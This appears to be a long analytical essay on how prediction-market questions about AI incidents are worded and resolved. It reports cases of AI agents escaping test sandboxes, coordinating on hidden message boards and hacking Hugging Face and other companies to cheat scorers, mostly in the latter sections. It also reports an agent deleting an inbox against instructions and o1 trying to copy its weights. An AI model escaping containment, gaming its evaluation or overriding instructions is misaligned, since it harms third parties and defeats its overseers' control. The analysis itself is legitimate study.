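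Agents also showed little inclination to leave. OpenClaw can wake an agent every 30 minutes to check for things to do and can run tasks on a schedule. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that their agents rarely used these features to work independently. The agents usually asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously.

The best argument on the other side came from a commenter, an AI agent calling itself Marvin. It argued that with so many agents running, at least one might do something unexpected. If each of 150,000 agents had a one-in-a-million chance of copying itself elsewhere during the month, the chance of at least one case would be about 14%. But the market's title also requires proof. If only one case in four left convincing evidence, the chance of a proven case would be about 4%.

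The best-known case that month of an agent disobeying its user wouldn't count under either text, because the agent deleted data rather than sending it to another host. Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had told her agent to confirm before acting. According to PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini*, it started deleting her inbox anyway, and she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone.

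### AI agents as traders

Seven comments in the Manifold thread carry a robot symbol, and all of the thread's arguments about proof appear in them. The human traders mostly talked about how quickly the software was spreading. The bots quoted prices of 50% to 53% up to the middle of February and 67% in the latest comment. One bot estimated the probability at 72% when the price was 53%, and bought another Ṁ20 of YES.

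The bots were answering two different questions, one based on the market's title and the other on its criteria, and nobody pointed out the difference. Those that cited security firms argued from the criteria, and one of them recognised that the main risk was how the creator would interpret the evidence. The agents that ran on OpenClaw addressed the title, writing about whether an agent would want to leave. Marvin claimed "zero interest in exfiltrating", and argued elsewhere in the thread that most agents gain more from building a reputation than from leaving, though one that had lost trust at home would have nothing to lose.

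Marvin's account of its own motives is weak evidence, as is any other agent's, because an owner can tell an agent what to post. Zenity Labs found that human operators could control and coordinate many agents at once with little effort on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

CalibratedGhosts went further in Manifold's *By March, will >10 agent on moltbook be jailbroken*, where it bought YES and then offered its own observations as evidence for the settlement. The market stood at 65% with 14 traders in February. To count, agents had to share sensitive information as well as be jailbroken. CalibratedGhosts reported that it had seen several agents post credentials in public. When a trader asked to see them, it refused, saying that passing them on would add to the harm. That was a responsible answer, but it left the other traders unable to check claims made by someone who stood to gain from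 a YES. CalibratedGhosts also admitted that some agents had posted their credentials without anyone tricking them, and that whether this was jailbreaking depended on the definition.

AI traders may well have an advantage when a market depends on news. In a debate on Manifold about whether agents could trade profitably, a bot account cited their reaction speed and round-the-clock coverage. Neither helps much in predicting how PierreS would interpret a sentence. If several agents run on the same model, they may also misread it in the same way, so a price based on their bets can reflect fewer independent opinions than there are traders.

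A human trader in PierreS's market raised the possibility that a bot told to make money on Manifold might find that it could bet on this market and then exfiltrate. That would arguably be the clearest YES, because the owner would have asked for profit and the bot would have chosen the method. There was also an easier way to cheat, because the criteria accept proofs of concept from independent researchers. Anyone holding YES shares could have staged a demonstration on their own machines and published it.

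Another AI agent, Terminator2, later opened a market, listed on Accrue's *(AGENT) Claudius Maximus*, on whether it would "exfiltrate itself from its cloud server" before 2027. The word "itself" removes the ambiguity in PierreS's title, but the market has a different weakness, because Terminator2, as its creator, would rule on whether Terminator2 had escaped. The market stood at 7% with 15 traders in June 2026.

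### After the deadline

There is no known record of how PierreS's market was settled, who settled it or why. The last known price is 67%, from February 23, five days before the deadline.

The market should have resolved YES under its criteria because of Cisco's test, and could have done so weeks earlier. Going by the title, however, it should have resolved NO, because no known report from before the deadline shows an agent moving itself to another computer unasked, and *Personality Self-Replicators*, written in March, still describes the uncontrolled spread of such agents as a threat that has yet to emerge.

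The price was therefore largely a forecast of whether PierreS would follow the title or the criteria. Suppose traders gave YES a 90% chance under the criteria and a 2% chance under the title. A price of 50% would imply a 55% chance that PierreS would follow the criteria, and a price of 67% a 74% chance. The rise during February needn't mean anyone had learned anything about what the agents were doing. A few purchases by bots could also have caused it.

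YES would have been the fairer ruling, because PierreS had most of February to correct the description and traders who read it carefully had good reason to rely on it. But a NO based on the title and a strict reading of "autonomously" would also have been defensible, so moderators would probably have let either ruling stand. Traders could have asked moderators for an N/A because the title and description conflicted, but that would have taken away the profit of anyone who had bought YES at 50% and sold at 67%.

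## Questions that count damage, deaths or official findings

Traders in PierreS's market had to guess whether an agent had to move itself or only some data. Other question writers try to avoid arguments over what an AI did, or why, by using measures that outsiders can check, namely money lost, people killed or an official body's conclusions. But somebody still has to decide whether an AI caused the loss and whether a human was to blame. Question writers handle this so differently that the same disaster could settle one question YES and another NO.

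### $100 million in damage

The user waterlilly's Manifold question, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, can resolve YES only if an AI causes more than $100 million in damage during 2026. The AI must operate in ways its developers did not intend, evade human oversight or behave autonomously in harmful ways. The market's probability was 22% with 23 traders on April 19, 2026, and reached 25% with 26 traders by May 9.

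The market resolves NO if the system was operating as designed, even harmfully, or if the damage came from human misuse. The design exclusion is harder to apply to a large language model than to an ordinary machine, because developers choose the model's training, tools and permissions but don't specify its individual decisions. A judge could therefore describe many harmful actions either as unintended or as the product of a poor design. The description, which a note attributes to AI, adds that most incidents so far have involved misuse, hallucinations or poor design rather than "true loss of control", but it doesn't explain how to tell them apart.

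OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) describes a February 2026 loss in which an autonomous bot called Lobstar Wilde misread a social media user's plea for a small donation and sent its entire holding of a cryptocurrency, worth $441,000. Nobody intended the transfer, which favours YES. But the bot had permission to send money and did not evade anyone, so a NO trader could blame its design. A loss 227 times larger would have passed waterlilly's threshold, but traders could still have disagreed about whether it counted.

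The other loss was $1.78 million at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 co-authored faulty code that undervalued a token and triggered mass liquidations. The sum is clear, but it is hard to call the error a loss of control, because "co-authored" suggests that a person shared the work and could have caught it.

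One trader found it hard to imagine an AI causing a $100 million incident without also being autonomous enough to "root itself permanently" in unsecured servers. Lobstar Wilde is a good counterexample, because it gave away everything it had without trying to spread, and would have lost more with a larger wallet.

The judge will have many incidents to consider. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, one of waterlilly's named sources, added 148 incident IDs between May and July 2026. But the market requires documented damage, so even the July breach of Hugging Face would count only if somebody showed that it did over $100 million in damage. The trader vee asked whether an event from before the market opened would count if it came to light later, and was told that any incident in 2026 counts. However, the criteria also require public documentation by December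 31, so an incident late in the year could fail because nobody had added up the damage in time.

### Negligence, terrorists and reviewed code

OlegEterevsky's market, compared earlier with vluzko's, requires $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. The incident must follow directly from the decisions, actions or output of a sufficiently advanced AI, and must not have happened without it. A chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves would count, as would the collapse of a building that an AI designed. OlegEterevsky promised not to bet on it.

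Traders soon raised cases in which humans and an AI shared the blame. One asked about an incident in which people had skipped a check of the AI that their contract required, and OlegEterevsky called this "a clear YES". Another suggested that a chatbot might have written the bug behind the CrowdStrike failure, a faulty security update that crashed computers around the world in 2024. OlegEterevsky was hesitant to blame the AI if a human had reviewed, edited and submitted the code. An AI is therefore still responsible if people skip a check, but may not be if they review its work and miss the fault. This rule is workable for software but fits poorly with the building example, because an engineer would normally sign off an AI's design.

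The rule for malicious use is similar. An incident counts if someone tells an AI to cause a disaster and leaves the details to it, but not if the AI is only a research assistant. The answer would be NO if terrorists used ChatGPT to build an ordinary bomb that they could have built from a manual. But OlegEterevsky would answer YES if ChatGPT invented a new type of bomb that made the explosion much bigger. If the terrorists planned everything else, ChatGPT would still be a research assistant, so the two comments would give opposite answers. The judge would also have to estimate how big the explosion would have been without ChatGPT.

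OlegEterevsky first planned to settle a year as N/A if it had only borderline events. A trader objected that this would take back profits from people who had already sold, and asked for a percentage instead. OlegEterevsky agreed to try for a definite YES or NO and perhaps use 50% otherwise, but considered finer percentages too subjective. If traders see a 20% chance of a clear case and a 30% chance of only borderline ones, the fair price is about 29% (0.2 / 0.7) when borderline years settle as N/A and 35% (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3) when they settle at 50%. Market creators on Manifold can no longer settle a market as N/A themselves, so OlegEterevsky would need a moderator's help to follow the original plan.

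On Manifold, the price for an incident by the end of 2025 fell from 15% in April 2025 to 8% on October 30, when the market had 71 traders. The price for the end of 2026 fell from 34% to 25%, while the price for 2030 stayed at 71%. The October prices imply an 18% chance of an incident in 2026 if none happened in 2025 ((0.25 − 0.08) / 0.92). That is not far below the 25% in waterlilly's market in May 2026, although waterlilly's threshold is only a tenth as high. The small gap could be due to the different dates, the small numbers of traders or waterlilly's exclusion of human misuse.

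The two markets also define damage differently. waterlilly's includes economic harm from market disruptions, while OlegEterevsky's generally excludes stock market swings. The difference matters a great deal when the damage threshold is large. In a discussion of *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a survey of such questions, a reader pointed out that the Chinese model DeepSeek reduced the value of technology shares by roughly $1 trillion merely by becoming popular. The survey's author found two questions whose criteria didn't explicitly exclude such a loss, but thought their creators had meant something more direct.

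Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026* has the most careful clauses on causation. Insiders must have activated the agent without meaning any harm, and the agent must do the damage by its own action. Code that a human approves doesn't count, but code that the agent deploys itself does. The creator added this clause after a trader asked about a billion-dollar bug written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Terminator2, the AI agent with a market on its own escape, replied that the clause would exclude most of the near-misses it had pictured. Under this rule, the Moonwell loss wouldn't count if a human had approved the code, however large the loss was. The market stood at 21% with 7 traders in April 2026.

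### Was it a malfunction?

One of these clauses came out of a forum post, *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, which asked for help with a draft question on an event "precipitated by AI" that caused 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage by 2032. One reply brought up MCAS, automatic flight-control software that people blame for more than 100 deaths in crashes of Boeing aircraft. MCAS was probably not AI, but a similar system with a small AI component might be. The reply recommended separating cases where the AI itself proved untrustworthy from cases where it worked reasonably well and people used it badly.

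Metaculus published the question with "malfunction" in its title, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. According to *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, the question's criteria require an AI system to behave unexpectedly and exclude disasters that humans ordered or caused through negligence, such as failing to monitor the AI properly. OlegEterevsky's "clear YES" would therefore resolve NO under these criteria. The forecast was 80% with 136 forecasters in January 2025 and was still 80% in late 2025. A stricter version, which requires 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, rose from 25% with 37 forecasters in December 2024 to 40% by late 2025.

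The negligence clause may be the hardest part to satisfy. After a disaster with 100 deaths, investigators will almost always find a missed warning or a skipped test. A strict administrator could then answer NO for nearly any such disaster, so 80% looks high unless forecasters expect a lenient reading.

### Counting the dead

Deaths seem easier to count than damage. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* explains that markets on human extinction work badly because nobody who bet on YES could collect. Scrooge McDuck therefore opened a series of markets on smaller AI disasters, hoping they would be "more falsifiable". In April 2025, prices ranged from 78% for a disaster that kills 100 people before 2040 to 7% for one that kills a billion. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040* was at 18% with 9 traders.

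But the criteria also require the AI to have done something that "most smart people" would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement. A disaster doesn't count if the AI was correctly following an authorised person's orders. A trader asked whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the pathogen. Scrooge McDuck hadn't decided, but said the AI would get less of the blame if there was an obvious human blunder or the laboratory had a poor safety record, and more if the AI's work explained why the pathogen was so infectious and deadly. Scrooge McDuck called it "shameful for a market maker to have big ambiguities" and considered synthetic plagues a massive risk.

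The same problem came up under Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*. A commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought this would most likely happen through somebody using AI to build a pandemic, then asked, "Would that even count?" The creator is not known to have answered. Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable* leaves even more open, because the method for counting "agentic" deaths is still to be decided. A trader asked whether medical errors would be enough or whether an AI had to blow up an office building.

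Questions with "rogue" in the title have stricter exclusions. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* requires a million deaths, and separate disasters can be combined if they happen within 365 days. The AI's actions must be unexpected and not reasonably predictable by its operators, and incidents in which operators knew the risks and ignored them don't count. In February 2026, with 8 traders, the prices added up to a 36% chance by 2050. Manifold's *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths*, which has the same wording and a 2045 deadline, stood at 24% with 3 traders in April 2025.

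This wording perversely makes the market harder to resolve YES as the danger becomes better known. The background text cites researchers who warn that misaligned AI could be catastrophic. If a developer reads those warnings, releases a system anyway and a million people die, a NO trader can argue that the developer knew the risk and ignored it. Metaculus' *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously, cause* would have covered disasters with as few as 100 deaths, but it was still awaiting approval in December 2024, and there is no known later version.

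Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035*, by the user cc6, counts deaths from the misuse of AI as well as its use. It draws on the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a project that catalogues risks from AI. An official report, or reliable news coverage of one, must name a deployed AI system as a primary cause. A trader who bought YES cited the use of AI weapons in Ukraine. The deaths must come from one incident or a clearly linked chain. But when another trader asked about a large fleet of self-driving cars that was safer than human drivers and still killed 1,000 people over time, cc6 said it would count.

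That answer is hard to reconcile with the text. If the fleet killed 100 people a year where human drivers would have killed 500, the market could resolve YES after ten years even though the technology had saved 4,000 lives. The price was 73% with 6 traders in February 2026, but that is not a forecast of AI going rogue.

A question by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, copied in Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, defines the primary cause as whoever is legally or morally at fault. If a bridge designed by an AI collapses, the AI is at fault if nobody reviewed the design, but if an engineer signed off on it, the engineer is. This definition is clearer than most of the alternatives, though courts can take years to assign fault and the question's deadline is 2027.

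Suppose an AI that runs a chemical plant releases a gas, and the deaths and damage pass every threshold. In one version, a saboteur orders a massacre and leaves the planning to the AI. In the other, nobody wants harm, but the operators skipped checks they knew were necessary. On the most natural readings, the questions would settle as follows.

| Question | Saboteur gives the order | Operators skip checks |
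|---|---|---|
| waterlilly, loss of control | No | Probably yes |
| OlegEterevsky, $1 billion or 100 deaths | Yes | Yes |
| Metaculus, AI malfunction | No | No |
| Scrooge McDuck, AI disaster | Possibly, if the saboteur had no authority | Depends how plain the blunder was |
| "Rogue AI", 1 million deaths | Probably no | No |
| Carlini, primary cause | Probably no | Probably no |
| cc6, 1,000 deaths | Yes | Yes, unless officials blame only people |

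Even the thresholds are hard to compare, because they equate a death with different sums of money. OlegEterevsky treats a death as equivalent to $10 million, Carlini's scale implies $1 million, and the stricter Metaculus question implies $200 million. In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported on an expert survey whose definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which implies $100,000 per death.

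### A question chosen for what it would reveal

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) instead asked whether, by 2050, developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems after it had sought power. The $5 million in the criteria is the minimum cost of developing the system, so the AI doesn't have to damage anything. The listed power-seeking acts include acquiring a large amount of computing power, taking over a bank account, manipulating people, hacking, and interfering with weapons.

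*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute found the question. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named the events that would change that estimate most, among those at least 10% likely to happen. One suggested power-seeking behaviour that leads to "conflicts that cause you to shut down AI system". The institute's writers turned such ideas into 75 questions and adjusted some thresholds so that neither answer was too close to certain.

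Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The shutdown question scored highest among those with deadlines after 2030 and went into a longer survey, with about 20 minutes per question. McCaslin and colleagues express the score as the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. An event that would change a forecaster's mind a lot still scores poorly if it is almost impossible. The shutdown question scored 1.59% among superforecasters and 3% among the five experts who answered. The highest-scoring of ten popular questions from Manifold and Metaculus reached 0.28% among the superforecasters.

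The experts put the chance of such a shutdown at 54%. Their average estimate of the extinction risk was 17%, rising to about 24% if the shutdown happened and falling to about 10% if it didn't. Superforecasters gave the shutdown a 38% chance. Forecasters on the public sites thought it more likely. In October 2024, the Metaculus forecast was 70%, based on 12 forecasters, and the Manifold figure was slightly lower.

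A loose reading of the criteria could explain some of that confidence. The question's title refers to a shutdown "due to" power-seeking, but the text requires only that the shutdown come "after" such behaviour, and it doesn't exclude behaviour in laboratory tests. OpenAI's o1 tried to copy its supposed weights in Apollo's test, so if OpenAI permanently shut o1 down to save money, a literal reader could answer YES. NO would be the better ruling given the title, but someone would have to establish why OpenAI shut the model down, and a company can have several reasons for retiring a model.

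Such a ruling would also make the question much less useful as a warning sign. If half of all YES rulings came from routine retirements that gave the experts no new information, a YES should raise their estimate only from 17% to about 20%. The survey measured how informative the event would be as respondents imagined it, but a careless ruling could resolve the question YES on a much less informative event.

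Other questions in the study show how hard it is to count harm and still test for intent. One expert described deceptive AI systems that cause deaths or economic costs while nobody knows what to do. The resulting question requires an AI-caused event that kills 200 people or does $2 billion in damage, followed by another at least two years later. It doesn't mention deception, so two accidents would be enough. A question on AI causing more than a million deaths does test for intent, because a panel of experts must decide that no human in nominal control meant the deaths to happen. It had the highest score of any question among superforecasters, 6.34%, although one person's strong opinion accounted for much of that.

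That question also requires the panel to judge that the world's response barely reduced the risk of a repeat. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) covers only this part. Its forecast stood at 69%, with 22 forecasters, in February 2025. That is the estimated chance that the response would be inadequate if the deaths occurred, and it doesn't measure how likely the deaths are.

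### Waiting for somebody official

cc6 also wrote Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data*, which has a deadline at the end of 2045 and stood at 61% with 3 traders in December 2025. A deployed AI must get into a restricted system, such as the controls of a power grid or files on making biological weapons, or give somebody else access against its operators' intentions. An official report, or major news coverage of official findings, must describe the incident. A government or international body must also call it a serious breach or use equivalent language.

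This leaves officials to judge how serious the breach was, which they are well placed to do. But the AI must also have acted "on its own initiative", without explicit instructions to break in, and the criteria don't clearly require the official report to include that finding. If a report describes a serious intrusion without establishing who directed the AI, cc6 or a moderator must decide, having seen less of the evidence than the investigators. The criteria allow broad instructions such as "improve our security" but not "steal these secrets". An order to test a network's defences by any means available would fall between the two.

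Official bodies may also keep quiet about the worst cases, because a government has good reasons not to announce that an AI got into its store of cyberweapons. The market excludes red-team exercises against simulated targets, unless officials later decide that the AI broke real restrictions. The exception is sensible, but it means the market could resolve YES over a laboratory exercise because of how an agency described it.

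Some questions rely on general opinion instead. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Metaculus resolved it as No on January 15, 2025, with 84 forecasters and a community prediction of about 1%. There is no known dispute over the ruling, and no known disaster that would have tested what "widely attributed" means.

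Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023), a question about AI agents, has gone unresolved for much longer. Forecasters predicted the date of the first report that somebody had used such a system to do significant real-world harm. Auto-GPT was an early program that let a language model set itself tasks and carry them out. The question was open from May 14 to June 10, 2023, and drew 43 forecasters. Their median date was May 5, 2024, with half of the probability between November 30, 2023, and January 13, 2025. The question was still unresolved in a copy from November 2025, as was a companion, Metaculus' *When will agentized-LLMs first cause harm* (2023), in a copy from August 2025.

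Metaculus had scheduled the resolution for January 1, 2027, so the delay doesn't prove that anybody disagrees about the answer. The administrators will have to choose among very different incidents. The case in which state-backed hackers directed Claude is a strong candidate, because the title is about harm that somebody "used" an agent to cause. Toews rejected the same case because humans had set the goals. The Replit agent's deletion of a database fits less well, since nobody used the agent to cause harm. There is no known ruling on either incident, and an earlier, less famous one could be the first.

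## Questions on AI breaking into other computer systems

In 2026, AI models from several developers broke into other companies' computers. Metaculus already had questions open about this kind of event. They omit most of the conditions that make questions about damage hard to settle, such as deaths or financial losses, and a computer's owner can normally say whether the AI had permission to access it. Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether an AI acted "independently" when people built it, started it and gave it a task.

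### "Reported" and "independently"

Metaculus question 16014 is about whether, before 2033, an AI will be "reported to have independently gained unauthorized access" to another system. Metaculus showed a community prediction of 95% in one copy from October 2024 and 91% in another from that month, which was on a page for a question by dschwarz and will_aldred. In June 2025, Metaculus again showed 95%. The number of forecasters, the resolution criteria and any fine print are unknown.

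Manifold's mirror market, *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, preserves the question's background text. The market stood at 88% with 40 traders in April 2025. According to the background, the interest is in "goal-oriented independent thought and action", especially acts that an AI's creators might not have predicted and that people usually consider wrong. In 2018 an AI controlled a network of hijacked computers in an attack that let a hacker reach data on more than 3 million users of TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website. The background describes this attack as falling short because the AI was helping a human, and says that no AI had yet done such a thing independently, "ie. without human guidance".

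Those three words are the only known definition of "independently". They may matter little on Metaculus, where administrators normally disregard background text. The mirror's creator has more reason to rely on them, because the April 2025 copy of the mirror links to the Metaculus question but includes no criteria of its own and no commitment to follow the Metaculus ruling. The two questions could therefore settle differently on the same facts.

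"Without human guidance" could mean that nobody was steering the AI during the break-in, or that nobody told it to attack that target. On the strictest reading, it means that nobody even gave the AI the goal that led to the break-in. That reading would exclude nearly every AI in use, because people give them tasks, so forecasters who put the chance at 95% are very unlikely to have read it that way.

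"Reported" is a low bar by comparison. On a literal reading, even a false report would count, such as the 2023 story about the Air Force drone, although an administrator would presumably want a credible source. A higher bar lowers the probability, as in cc6's market on AI systems that get into restricted high-risk systems, which requires official findings. It stood at 60% with 5 traders on Manifold in February 2026, even though its deadline is thirteen years later than 16014's.

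In December 2024, Metaculus ran the same question with a much nearer deadline. *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), question 30878, was open from December 9 to 10, and its 29 forecasters gave a 5% chance of a YES before 2025. At a constant rate, a 95% chance between October 2024 and the end of 2032 works out to about 31% a year, or about 2% for the last three weeks of December. The other three percentage points could reflect forecasters' worry that administrators would count something already in the news, such as Apollo's tests of o1, published four days before the question opened. Metaculus resolved the question No.

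Metaculus question 34397, *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), is about the date of the first such access. Its full title ends "outside its designated environment" and contains neither "reported" nor "independently", so forecasters would instead have to argue about what counts as the designated environment. If hackers point an AI at a bank, one could say that the bank is the environment they designated. The resolution criteria are unknown, as is the content of the question's ten comments.

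In June 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was June 6, 2029. It moved to July 10, 2028, a month later, with 14 forecasters, and to November 20, 2028, in November, with 16. Between July and November, the lower quartile moved from January 30 to April 8, 2027, so by November forecasters saw a 25% chance that an AI would do this before April 8, 2027. With so few forecasters, two new forecasts could account for the change since July.

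### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, 2026. It describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion earlier that week from a pattern of suspicious signals. The company's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It informed law enforcement and did not know which model had powered the attack.

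A trader who held YES on 16014 could not yet have been confident. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the breach one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack, but nobody had publicly identified who launched the agent. A criminal could have told it to target Hugging Face, much as the state-backed hackers had directed Claude the year before.

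That changed on July 21, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype, were responsible. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found an unknown flaw in the server that supplied them with software packages and got out through it.

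According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, an agent tried to get out through the package server on May 8 because its training task needed files it couldn't reach. Other agents soon found that they could leave notes for one another on the server. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of it. A monitoring alert led staff to the activity on June 27, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The server failed on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes the agents had used, and resumed the tests on July 7, but agents found another way out the next day.

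They were inside Hugging Face's production systems from July 11 to July 13. They ran commands on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines, copied credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In the same attack, they also used four accounts on other online services. The account owners' credentials were exposed on the internet.

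OpenAI learned of its part in the breach about a week after it happened. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any OpenAI data. Two days later, an alert about strange activity in its own network led OpenAI to start an investigation, and on July 20 staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. The attribution is unusually strong because the victim and the developer each had part of the evidence.

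In the two companies' first accounts, only OpenAI gave a motive, saying that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. METR, whose staff investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that the agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they anticipated that the automated scorer might check how they had got their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as the investigators know, no such check existed.

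METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, or a single agent with helpers. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, had to rely on unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, and did not examine what happened inside OpenAI's network after July 13.

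### Models told that they had no internet access

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and announced on July 30 that Claude models had broken into three organisations. It later found a fourth case. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper that compares the year's incidents, describes all four as hacking exercises from one outside partner. The instructions did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack, and they said it had no internet access when it did, because somebody had set up the environment wrongly.

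In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that the model had recognised that on the real internet this would be an attack and "not okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then decided that the environment was staged and went ahead.

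These cases meet the "unauthorized" condition as clearly as the OpenAI breach, since the owners had not agreed to any of it. They meet the "independently" condition less clearly. If testers tell a model to attack the systems around it, say that none of them are connected to the internet and set no limits, the testers are responsible for much of what follows. A follow-up result supports this, as Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once Anthropic added signs that the attack was unauthorised. Before that, it had recognised that its target was a real company but took being able to reach the company as permission. The excuse is less convincing for Mythos 5. In another experiment, it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers, which casts some doubt on how firmly it believed it was in a simulation.

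There were similar reports about other developers' models. Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. IST also describes an OpenAI model that was explicitly told to post its results only on Slack, but spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post on the code-sharing site GitHub. This is strong evidence that the model acted independently, since it went against a human's instruction. But GitHub is open to the public, so the only barrier the model is known to have broken was OpenAI's own.

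In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. IST considers this the most worrying of the summer's cases. It would still not meet the criteria of question 16014, because the maintainer refused and the agent gained no access.

The public learned of nearly all this from the developers. Whyte, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in VCU News' *Here’s how a second major hacking incident is exposing the fragility*, thought the most striking part of Anthropic's announcement was that "nobody noticed". The earliest case in the announcement dated from April. Fortune (2026) points out that even the Hugging Face breach is public only because both companies chose to disclose it. A delay of three months matters little for a question that runs until 2033, but Question 30878 would have resolved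 No even if a model had broken into a company in late 2024 and its developer had discovered the break-in the following spring.

### Did the models act on their own?

Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University told the university's VCU News that in one sense the AI did hack a company by itself, because it determined so much of what happened between the objective and the outcome. In another sense, he said, it only did what AI systems have done for years. The testers supplied the objective, computing power, tools and environment, and the models found an odd solution, like an AI that is asked how to cross a river and proposes building a tower and toppling it over the water. Whyte warned against confusing autonomy with intention.

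Others played the incident down further. *Did OpenAI’s models go rogue?*, by Databarracks, a company that sells data recovery services, argues that the AI did exactly what its testers had asked, though in an unexpected way. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* distinguishes what the models did from what the systems around them permitted, under the heading "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI".

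Scott Alexander had already conceded several such points in Astral Codex Ten, including that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, that OpenAI had removed some of the guardrails, and that it may have built the sandbox badly. But he rejects the conclusion, arguing that an AI doing what it was told in a way nobody wanted is how "misalignment was always going to work". His example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that follows its instruction to make as many paperclips as possible by converting the whole world into paperclips, which kills everyone.

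Alexander is right that a task from a human doesn't make an AI's behaviour harmless or intended, but his argument is about misalignment, and 16014 is about independence. An AI could be badly misaligned while a person steers it, and under the background text, human guidance is the only thing that must be absent. He also cites the writer Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as in this case, and a rogue AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Someone who accepts that distinction can deny that the models went rogue and still answer YES to 16014, because the word "rogue" isn't in the title.

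The strongest argument for NO is that OpenAI had asked for hacking. OpenAI says the test prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation through complex attack paths. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that nobody outside the company knows the exact wording. The argument would have some force if the prompt told models to succeed by any means, since that is a form of guidance, but very little if it told them to stay inside the sandbox.

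METR's findings support a YES resolution whatever the prompt said. The agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined anyway, though at least one thought it malicious and refused. Since agents on the same test made opposite choices, the instructions evidently didn't determine what they did. Many agents did take orders, but the orders came from other agents, so this was not human guidance. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

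Staff saw the agents misusing the package server in June and let the run continue. A NO trader might also cite this, but the attack on Hugging Face was still two weeks away, and failing to stop a model is different from directing it.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) separates what the models could do from what they chose to do. Epoch AI was not surprised by their ability, since earlier tests had shown that models of this class could carry out such an attack. It considers their choice to attack a real company just to cheat on a test very important. The word "independently" concerns that choice, and forecasters could not have learned about it from scores on hacking tests alone.

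Courts may not provide an answer either. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether a company could be liable under the main US computer-crime law when the intruder is an autonomous agent. In Britain the basic offence requires a person who intends to gain unauthorised access, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that there was one here. The access is "independent" because there was no such person, so a question that required a conviction could fail in exactly the cases it was written for. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he does not plan to sue.

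### What should have settled, and when

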